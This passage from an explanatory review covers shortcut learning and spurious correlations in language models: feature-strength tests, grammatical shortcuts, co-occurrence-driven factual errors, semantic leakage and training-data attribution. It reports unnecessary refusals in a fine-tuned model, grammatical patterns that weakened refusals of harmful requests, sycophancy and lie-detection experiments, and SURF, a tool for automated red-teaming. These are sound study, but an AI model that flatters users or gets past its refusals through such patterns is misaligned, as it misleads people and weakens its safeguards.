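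In one example, the training set contains only Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. The test set contains Spanish prose and English code. A classifier will label the Spanish prose X if it has learned to recognise Spanish, and Y if it has learned to recognise code. Fine-tuned classifiers labelled the text by language. The researchers also trained on the opposite combinations (here Spanish prose and English code), for a total of 1,326 tests.

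They compared two kinds of classifier. One was Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion weights, which they fine-tuned to answer X or Y. The other was a linear probe on the unmodified model's internal vectors, averaged over the passage. For each test they calculated D(A, B), the average log-odds with which the classifier followed feature A instead of feature B. They then looked for a single number s for each feature, its strength, such that

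D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

As with chess ratings, the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the classifier will follow. Strengths of 8 and 3, for example, give odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of the stronger feature. To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest, and predicted the result for the missing pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes, compared with about 67% when based on differences in vocabulary alone.

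Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. In one test, a classifier trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths grouped a dry account of how underground clockwork engines cause the tides with the truths, at odds of about 270 to 1. A developer who used this data to build a lie detector would have built a detector of emotional language instead. The weak features mostly stayed weak in a model with 27 billion weights, though harmful advice became considerably stronger with fine-tuning.

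For probes, a short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose that the two values of feature A shift the average vector by +a or −a from a common centre, and those of feature B by +b or −b. The two training classes then differ along the direction a + b, so the probe's weights point roughly that way. Its score for a passage with A but without B is

(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature shifts the vector more, and the squares match those in the two-feature model of gradient descent. This account explains fine-tuning less well. A feature's strength in fine-tuning had a rank correlation of 0.63 with its shift in the averaged vector and 0.85 with its shift at the last token, just before the model answers.

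Fine-tuned classifiers and probes also responded differently to instructions. When the prompt named the wanted feature, for example by asking the model to sort passages by how many specific figures they contain, fine-tuned classifiers usually relied more on that feature. In the larger model, this happened even when the feature was lying. Probes responded little, because the instruction hardly changed the model's vectors for the passage itself.

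A single strength score per feature doesn't fully predict how a fine-tuned model will classify passages. A model fine-tuned on passages that were either confident and happy or hesitant and sad sorted by mood, but when the training passages were either confident and sad or hesitant and happy, it sorted by confidence. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label.

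AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they give the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. Their main worry is that the features' strengths could partly reflect how the AI wrote the passages, since Spanish affects every word of a passage while a lie may take up only one sentence. To check this, they made the weaker features more intense, for instance by making every sentence a lie. This shifted the log-odds by 3.7 on average for fine-tuning and 0.2 for probes, enough to change some close results but not the decisive ones.

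### Grammatical patterns tied to subject areas

Models that follow instructions can learn shortcuts from how people phrase a task. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied grammatical patterns, which they defined as sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If most questions with this pattern are about geography, a model might answer "France" because of the pattern and the name, without using the rest of the question.

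To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on 21,606 sentences that stated facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. They then asked the models to complete sentences in five versions, testing each version with both the pattern the model had learned for that kind of fact and a pattern from another subject area. The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The examples use the pattern for countries, and each needs a place name to complete it.

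| Version of the prompt | Example | Usual pattern | Pattern from another area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | "… is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | "… is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | "… is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same pattern | "… operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.22 | 0.27 |
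| Paraphrase, different pattern | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between …" | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Larger models were no more robust. With the exact wording, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 0.94 to 0.40 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

The fall is good evidence that the models tied patterns to subject areas, but it is less clear that this was a mistake. Each training sentence linked two names without specifying how, so the pattern was the main clue to the connection. For instance, one test used the pattern for countries in a sentence about what the United Kingdom is associated with. The model answered "England", which counted as an error because the expected answer was "London".

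The pattern alone was also not enough for high accuracy. Shaib and colleagues give an example in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but accuracy with random words was only 0.22. The high score with antonyms is hard to interpret because swapping in antonyms can leave the meaning almost unchanged. For example, lacking a detachment means much the same as having a connection.

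Shaib and colleagues next looked for the effect in models they had not trained, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection that presents each task in a fixed set of wordings. When classifying the sentiment of short messages, with synonyms in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.85 with grammatical patterns from the task's own area and 0.48 with others. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. However, a pattern counted as belonging to the area if the model had already answered correctly with its exact wording, so a model that did worse with some wordings than others would also show a gap. Only OLMo 2 is known to have been trained on these tasks, and the study did not include reasoning models. Shaib and colleagues also found that unrelated grammatical patterns could make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

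### How few examples are enough

A network can also learn a spurious correlation that appears in only a few training examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added an artificial pattern to a few training images from one class. They then added it to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, altering one to three of the 50,000 or more training images was enough to clearly raise this count. Small squares in a corner generally had less effect.

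A linear model shows how so few examples can matter. Suppose a pattern of size a appears in a fraction γ of the examples, always with the same label, and that the other features leave an error r on those examples. In the rest of the data, the pattern's input is zero except for random variation with variance s². With the squared loss, the best weight for the pattern corrects this much of the error:

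r × γa² / (γa² + s²)

If s² is zero, the pattern corrects the whole error however rare it is, because a large weight adds no error on the other examples. When three in 50,000 examples contain the pattern, it corrects about 86% of the error if a² is 100,000 times s², but only about 6% if a² is 1,000 times s². Yang and colleagues' own theory similarly predicts that a pattern that stands out enough has a large effect as soon as the share of altered examples rises above zero.

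They also tested natural backgrounds, such as autumn scenery or water, using about 39,000 training photographs of 60 kinds of object. They removed all photographs with a given background from the training data, then put back ten that showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, the network became significantly more likely to predict that object for other photographs with the same background. This result is more relevant to ordinary data than the results with artificial patterns, but it shows that ten examples are not always enough for a network to learn a spurious correlation.

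An ordinary test would probably miss these correlations, since accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. They can also reveal private data. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any face on a pink background. Anyone who noticed this could infer that the photograph was in the training data.

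Adding random noise to the input increases s² in the formula, and a penalty on squared weights adds another term beside it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, both reduced the effect of rare patterns without removing it. But noise can make networks rely more on a common shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on digits whose colour usually matched the label. The networks learned colour before shape, and noise made them rely more on colour. Noise may reduce the effect of rare patterns because it hides faint or small ones, and increase reliance on colour because it obscures a digit's shape more than its colour. Smaller batches made the networks rely less on colour.

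### Larger models and more varied training

Larger model size and longer training weaken some shortcuts. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) tested how much models rely on word overlap in natural language inference, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. Larger models relied on it much less, and models stopped relying on it when fine-tuned for longer. The two-feature model predicts this effect of longer training when a few examples contradict the shortcut. Bandel and colleagues also found evidence that the advantage of larger models comes from pretraining.

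Current models still depend on familiar words in some tests. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the nouns in questions about causes and about what would have happened in other circumstances. Nine frontier models lost an average of 29.6 percentage points of accuracy on one set of questions and 18.0 on another. Smaller models lost less, 27.0 and 11.1 points, partly because they were less accurate to begin with. Some of the loss does not come from shortcuts, because answering a common-sense question can legitimately require knowing what a noun refers to, and replacing the noun may remove that information.

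The fine-tuning method that best resists spurious correlations varies by task. Scale Labs' *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from people's preferences, using data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious correlation. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. The preference methods were relatively robust in mathematics, while ordinary fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that depended heavily on context.

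More varied data can have a much larger effect. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the MultiNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100% in every category, and its score on the ordinary test didn't fall. Part of the gain came from learning the new sentence types. A separate test swapped the nouns in sentences such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". Where word overlap was misleading, accuracy on this test rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

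Adding examples can also introduce new shortcuts. In one version, the added pairs included passive sentences that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then misclassified every passive example whose hypothesis was entailed, apparently because it had learned to treat the passive as a sign of non-entailment. Deleting examples can do the same. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it a clue to those labels instead.

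Classifiers can keep using strong shortcuts even when the training data contain many counterexamples. The researchers who measured feature strength also trained classifiers on three of the four combinations of two features. For language and code, for example, they could add English code to the usual Spanish code and English prose, with labels that followed the weaker feature. The classifier could then handle the missing fourth combination in 69% of feature pairs. It usually failed when the difference in strength between the two features was above about 12.7, and most of those failures involved weak features such as lying.

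## Factual errors caused by words that appear together

A language model can answer a factual question wrongly because a wrong answer appears with the subject of the question more often than the right one does. The capital of Canada is Ottawa, but if more training documents mention Canada with Toronto than with Ottawa, a model that relies on which words appear together may answer "Toronto". *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) uses this hypothetical example to explain what it calls co-occurrence bias.

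The joint count of two names is the number of training documents that mention both. The conditional co-occurrence divides it by the number that mention the subject:

P(answer | subject) = documents with both / documents with the subject

Suppose a million documents mention Canada, and 80,000 of these also mention Toronto and 30,000 also mention Ottawa. The conditional probabilities are then 8% and 3%. For a single subject, the raw counts and the conditional probabilities rank the possible answers in the same order, but the conditional probabilities also allow comparisons between famous and obscure subjects.

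Toronto starts with an advantage of about 2.7 to 1 here. If the model has learned that the word "capital" favours Ottawa by 20 to 1, Ottawa will still lead by 7.5 to 1. If it has learned a ratio of only 2 to 1, it will answer "Toronto".

### Wrong answers with higher counts

Kang and Choi tested GPT-J and three smaller models, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. The models completed sentences such as "The capital of Canada is" for 41 kinds of fact. They were less accurate when the right answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents that mention the subject. When asked who owns Bell Labs, for example, GPT-J answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744.

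In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer had a higher joint count than the right one. This share rose from 15% when the right answer appeared in more than about half of the documents that mentioned the subject to 95% when it appeared in almost none. Part of this rise is arithmetic, because nearly any wrong answer has a higher count than a right answer that almost never appears with the subject. But even for the rarest facts, the wrong answers appeared in an average of 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, so they were not arbitrary. Some of them may have been names such as "France", which appear alongside many subjects.

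Larger models answered more accurately, and fine-tuning on some of the facts raised accuracy on the others, but neither removed the correlation between accuracy and co-occurrence. Even on facts included in the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned models did worse when the two names had rarely appeared together in pretraining. The correlation also appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although for these models the Pile was only a stand-in for the real training data.

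### Changing the counts

Correlations like these cannot show that the counts cause the errors, but training experiments can. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements that shared most of their tokens. One version of a statement led to answer A and a rarer version led to answer B. The researchers then measured how often a model gave answer A to the rarer version, relative to how often it gave A where A was right. This relative error rate R rose with the logarithm of the ratio P between the two versions' frequencies:

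R = α × log(P / P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. Raising the imbalance from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as many errors as raising it from 5:1 to 50:1. The training data contained no false statements, so the errors must have come from the imbalance. Larger models made more errors, but this may not apply to ordinary pretraining, since the training data were small sets of random token sequences.

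In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts. They then continued training three existing models, varying how much more often one shared fact appeared with one person than with the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more a model favoured the person who appeared with that fact more often. The size of this frequency effect varied greatly between models. The difference in log probability per token rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in one model, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in another.

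### Errors about facts the model knows

A model can make such an error even when it has learned the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models without web search on 2,925 questions. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a question might ask which physicist, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, taught at a university but did not formulate special relativity.

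| Model | Errors, little or no reasoning | Errors, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable to the other models'. When the researchers supplied profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time. They also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. For 61% of the errors Claude made with little reasoning, it had answered both questions correctly.

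The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so they were not simply choosing the more famous name. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from links between particular people and particular institutions, prizes or fields. However, they could not count these links in the models' training data, and combining several facts about two people may be difficult for other reasons.

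### Surnames that predict birthplaces

The most detailed experiment on spurious correlations in factual answers used people who do not exist. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, generated 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They linked surnames to attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person's attribute was the one linked to the surname. Otherwise the researchers drew it at random from all k possible values, so the surname's usual value was correct with probability

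ρ + (1 − ρ) / k

With 100 possible cities, this is 1% at ρ = 0 and about 90% at ρ = 0.9.

They pretrained GPT-2-style models on 10,000 of the people, describing each in 50 ways, and fine-tuned the models on questions about 5,000 of them. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of known people and of strangers, created by changing known people's middle names. As ρ rose, the models increasingly gave strangers the city associated with their surname, and did so confidently.

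The researchers tested five detectors of false answers. Three used the model's output probabilities, one used its attention patterns, and one was a linear probe on its internal vectors. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their scores fell sharply as ρ rose. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights.

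In this test, every answer about a stranger counts as false. But if new people came from the same source as the training data, a model that named the surname's usual city with 90% confidence would be right about 90% of the time, so its confidence would be justified. The detectors failed at the slightly different task of distinguishing answers the model had stored from answers it had inferred. Users still need that distinction, because an inferred birthplace is wrong for people who don't fit the pattern.

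Wang and colleagues also tried to teach the models to answer "I don't know" by adding questions about unfamiliar people, paired with that reply, to the fine-tuning data. As ρ rose, models with 100 million to 1 billion weights refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people, and larger models did no better.

In one moderately sized model, the lost accuracy on known people came almost entirely from unnecessary refusals. The model hardly ever gave a known person the wrong attribute, so the surname pattern supplied answers the model had not learned but did not override those it had. This differs from the Bell Labs example. One likely reason is that the model was trained on 50 descriptions of each person, including people who did not fit the pattern. Learning to refuse questions about one attribute did not lead to refusals on the others.

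The wording of a question can have a similar effect to surnames. When the researchers linked a question's form to the attribute it asked about, detection and refusal again got worse. This link resembles the one between grammatical patterns and subject areas in the previous section.

### Real questions and Wikipedia counts

To check whether the same problem affects real facts, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models. They asked each question ten times and took the most common answer. They then measured how closely the names in the question and the answer were linked on Wikipedia:

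J = articles that mention both / articles that mention either

When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. J with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one.

As J rose, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated the same answer more often. The detectors from the first experiment, which could be tested on the two smaller models, all got worse as J rose, and most were barely better than guessing in the group of questions with the highest J.

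These results are consistent with the controlled experiment but are much weaker evidence. Wikipedia is only part of the models' training data, and nobody changed the counts to see whether the answers would change. A high J can also mean that the answer is true, which would be a good reason for confidence. J is also low whenever one name is much more common than the other. If a town appears in 1,000 articles, all of which mention its country, and the country appears in 100,000, J is only 0.01.

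### Why confidence cannot separate the two cases

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that any learner that generalises well will be confident about strangers who fit a strong correlation. It concerns kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from its similarity to the training inputs:

f(x) = Σ_i c_i K(x, x_i)

Here K measures similarity, and training chooses the numbers c_i. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this, with the neural tangent kernel as K.

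In the simplified data, each label is +1 or −1. In one region of the input space, 99% of inputs have the label +1, and in another, 99% have the label −1. These regions represent surnames with a typical birthplace. Elsewhere, the labels are random. The best prediction for an unseen input is the average label in its region, which is 0.98, −0.98 or 0. A detector flags an answer as unreliable if its confidence, the absolute value of the model's output f(x), falls below a threshold.

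The table gives the approximate confidence of three kinds of learner, given enough data.

| Learner | Seen, correlated | Unseen, correlated | Seen, random | Unseen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on complex functions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats only near-identical inputs as similar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fits every example and generalises | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 |

The second learner makes detection easy but learns nothing about new inputs. The third learner is the closest to a language model, which stores many individual facts and also generalises. Where the labels are random, the third learner's confidence shows which inputs it has seen. In the correlated regions of this idealised case, only a threshold between 0.98 and 1 could separate seen inputs from unseen ones, and random variation in a real network's confidence would easily hide such a small gap.

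The proof covers only detectors that use confidence. Tong and colleagues built one that instead removes the word with the most influence on an answer and measures how the model's preferences change. If a misleading word caused an error, removing it often makes the model switch to the right answer. If the original answer was right, removing the word that supported it usually leaves the model without a clear preference. On the scientist questions whose facts the model had learned, this detector had an AUROC of 0.91, while three detectors based on uncertainty scored between 0.52 and 0.59. Its AUROC was lower on school mathematics problems, about 0.75, probably because those errors rarely depend on a single word. The detector also must be trained on examples of right and wrong answers.

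### Images and captions

Models that connect images with text also depend on co-occurrence. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. The version they used was trained on 400 million captioned images. For pairs of words in the captions, they calculated PMI, the measure of association that Gururangan and colleagues used for words and labels. They generated 200,000 images, each showing an object for CLIP to recognise and something else. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest.

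The image generator may draw unusual combinations badly, so a second test used real photographs with a small picture of another object pasted in. The gap was still 10 points, so even a familiar object is harder for CLIP to recognise when it appears in an unusual combination. Larger versions of CLIP reduced the gap on the generated images only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

LLaVA, which combines CLIP with a language model to answer questions about images, had gaps of about 15 points on two tests. On yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was "yes", it answered "yes" more often when the words in the question had a high PMI. A tendency to answer "yes" to familiar combinations of words raises accuracy on these questions, but would cause errors when the image doesn't contain what the question describes.

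### Irrelevant words in a prompt

Irrelevant details in a prompt can also affect a model's answer through their associations. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Given a sentence about a woman who got cold feet when it was her turn to speak, it wrote that she hurt her ankle the next day.

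They compared 109 prompts like these with versions that left out the irrelevant word, and counted how often including the word made the output closer to it in meaning. Without leakage, this would happen half the time. Across 13 models and three measures of similarity, it happened 61% to 86% of the time. Instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than their base models. The rate doesn't measure how far the output moved towards the word.

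Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether leakage could be an inference about the person, since somebody who likes yellow could conceivably choose a yellow bus. They attached the irrelevant detail to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine of their models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

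The same thing happened with gender stereotypes. When someone merely encountered something associated with women, such as a shop they walked past, the models described the person as female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for neutral prompts. Across all the stereotypes, the mere presence of a stereotyped activity had 73% of the effect of the person taking part in it. A test that covers only people's own jobs and hobbies would miss this effect.

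*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) describes leakage as a by-product of learned associations that can make text richer. Neighbouring sentences in ordinary writing are usually about related things, so it can make sense for earlier words to influence how a model continues a story. That influence does harm when the question has a definite answer, or when the prompt gives no evidence either way, as with the passer-by's gender.

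### When co-occurrence is good evidence

Words often appear together because a fact connects them. Kang and Choi found that picking the answer with the highest joint count from a list of answers of the right kind gave the correct one for about 60% of facts, which matched GPT-J. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment showed that a model loses facts when the documents that mention both names are removed from its training data, so a network that ignored co-occurrence would know much less.

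A strong association also does not show that an answer is wrong. When Tong and colleagues hid a key word in the scientist questions, the model's preference shifted by about as much for right answers (0.50) as for wrong ones (0.45). *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that the frequency of an answer's wording in the training data is a weak predictor of whether the answer is true, but that combining it with the model's own probabilities works better than using those probabilities alone.

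Learning only which words appear together gives a model limited knowledge of a fact. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. After training on plain statements, the model answered every simple question correctly but only 39% of questions that combined two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. It also gave "Copperton" almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not".

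They then taught the same facts indirectly. For example, a passage might give three cities a colour each and add that the capital of Andoria is the green one. All three cities appear equally often with Andoria, so the model has to use the colours to work out which is the capital. Accuracy stayed at 100% on simple questions and rose to 92.5% on questions that combined two facts. A Llama model with 70 billion weights showed nearly the same contrast, with 35% accuracy after training on the plain statements and 91% after training on the indirect ones, so greater size did not make the plain statements more useful.

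## Finding out which unintended signals a model has learned

Suppose someone asks a model whether France or Brazil is larger, and it answers "France". It may have picked the more familiar name, as Chan and colleagues' models did early in training, or the name that came first. It may also have learned a wrong figure for Brazil's area. Measuring the model's uncertainty would not show which explanation is right, because a model that relies on a strong correlation is usually confident. Researchers can look for the cause in the training text, in the effects of individual training examples, in the model's answers to altered questions, or in its internal vectors.

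### Searching the training text

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so search tools sort the corpus in advance. The index behind *Infini-gram* (2024) lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All the places where "France" begins then form one block, and the length of the block is the number of times "France" appears. Finding each end of the block in a list of 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps, because each step halves the part of the list left to search.

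The same index can predict the next word from the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in the corpus. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the formula:

P(word | context) = count(longest matching run + word) / count(longest matching run)

If the run occurs 20 times and "snow" follows it 18 times, the probability is 0.9. The model could have stored a long run that nearly always continues the same way.

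Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used such an index to link the answers of OLMo models to their full training data, which for the 32-billion-weight model is 3.2 billion documents. The tool works in four steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer such stretch.
2. Multiply the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
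3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and rank the documents by BM25, a standard search score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

The second step favours unusual wording over length. The frequencies of six tokens that each make up 1% of the text multiply to 10⁻¹², while those of four tokens that each occur once in 100,000 multiply to 10⁻²⁰, so the tool ranks the shorter stretch higher.

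The tool took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on one machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no graphics processors. It found that one calculation step in a correct solution to a competition problem appeared word for word in the data from the later stages of training. However, Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

The tool can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. The tool worked well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did.

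For the question about France and Brazil, counts are more useful than matching passages. Given the correlation of 0.62 between area and mentions in Chan and colleagues' training text, and if the logarithms of both are roughly bell-shaped, the more frequently mentioned country is the larger one in

1/2 + arcsin(0.62)/π ≈ 71%

of pairs. A model that scored 71% might therefore know nothing about areas. The counts show that the shortcut would pay off, but not that the model uses it.

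### Attributing an answer to training examples

The most direct test of whether a training example matters is to remove it and train the model again. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that this is infeasible, because it takes one training run per example. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

influence(z, q) = g_q · H⁻¹ g_z

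Here g_z lists the slopes of the loss on training example z with respect to every weight, and g_q does the same for a test question q and its answer. The Hessian H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss as the weights change. With n training examples, removing z should raise the loss on q by about the influence divided by n.

Curvature can change which training example has more influence. In a model with two weights, let g_q be (1, 1), and let two training examples have slopes of (2, 0) and (0, 1). The dot products of these slopes with g_q are 2 and 1. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, dividing by the curvature gives influences of 0.5 and 2, which reverses the order. This happens because the rest of the data strongly constrain the first weight, so removing one example hardly moves it.

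For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method approximates it. Gradient similarity leaves H out and compares the slopes directly, much as the neural tangent kernel does. TrackStar, the method of *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), estimates the curvature from average products of compressed slopes. K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature using two much smaller matrices. Both of these estimates require an extra pass over the training data.

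The first results at the scale of large language models were mixed. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study found that influential texts resembled the test text more in surface features than in meaning. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that, for models with 7 and 35 billion weights, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. TrackStar was worse than BM25 at finding passages that state a fact.

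Either the methods had failed or the models had learned facts from unexpected texts. To find out which, Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences that showed a certain property. They then studied only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences probably explained the difference. For one grammatical pattern ("There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"), up to 86% of the ten most influential sentences had the property, compared with 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts.

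For facts in the Wikipedia-trained model, 66% of the top sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the single-name sentences may not be errors, because the researchers had also removed many single-name sentences, and these may teach a model which answers are common. Others probably ranked high because the researchers scaled all slopes to the same length, which gives a lone name more weight in a very short text such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

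To investigate why the model answered "France", one could score each training text for both "France" and "Brazil", then subtract the Brazil score from the France score. If sentences that merely mention France ranked highest, that would support the familiarity explanation, but only weakly, since sentences with a single name also rank high for facts the model has learned correctly.

Attribution is even harder when many documents teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented functions, so they knew which documents taught each one. They measured recall, the share of a function's N documents that a method ranked in its top N. When the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for the TRAK method and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC.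 BM25 did well throughout, but its task was easy because every function had a distinctive name.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss function. As in gradient starvation, a token that the model already predicts confidently contributes almost nothing to the gradient, even if it states the fact in question. They replaced the cross-entropy with −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the token's predicted probability, because the gradient of this function does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. They also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together these changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

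They also checked the scores by retraining on a separate set of facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 8% with the old loss and 40% with the new one. For EK-FAC, both changes together raised the drop from 30% to 46%. This is the best evidence that attribution can identify documents that matter as a group. Predicting the effect of a particular deletion is harder, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of deleting or reweighting examples.

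One reason is that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. Eichin and colleagues avoid this assumption by analysing individual updates, but their method requires saved checkpoints. Another reason is that "the effect of an example" is ambiguous. Biderman and colleagues point out that some methods estimate the effect an example would have if developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate the effect it had in the actual run, where later examples have more influence.

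### Testing behaviour

The easiest tests to run need only the model's answers. Suppose a model answers "France" when asked which of two countries is larger. If it chose France because the name is familiar, it should give the same answer when asked which is smaller, whereas a model that has learned the countries' areas should switch. Reversing the order of the names tests whether the model favors the first one.

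No change to the prompt can make Brazil less famous and leave everything else about it the same, so here researchers compare groups of questions. In one group the more familiar country is the larger, and in the other it is the smaller. Suppose the model decides a share f of its answers by familiarity and gets a share a of the rest right. Then

accuracy when the familiar name is right = f + (1 − f)a

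accuracy when the familiar name is wrong = (1 − f)a

The difference between the two scores is f. A model that scores 90% and 60% would be choosing by familiarity 30% of the time, and its average score of 75% would not show this. The calculation assumes that the groups are otherwise equally difficult. If questions about large but obscure countries are harder for other reasons, f will be too high. A regression such as Chan and colleagues' can account for several explanations at once, provided the researchers have thought of them.

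*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes SURF, a tool that automates the search for triggers nobody has thought of. SURF starts from a description of unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five randomly chosen attributes, such as "in Russian" or "about cars", and another scores the responses. Attributes that appear in high-scoring cases become more likely to be chosen in the next round. A full search for one behaviour can take 15 runs of 20 rounds, with 360 prompts per round, for a total of 108,000 prompts.

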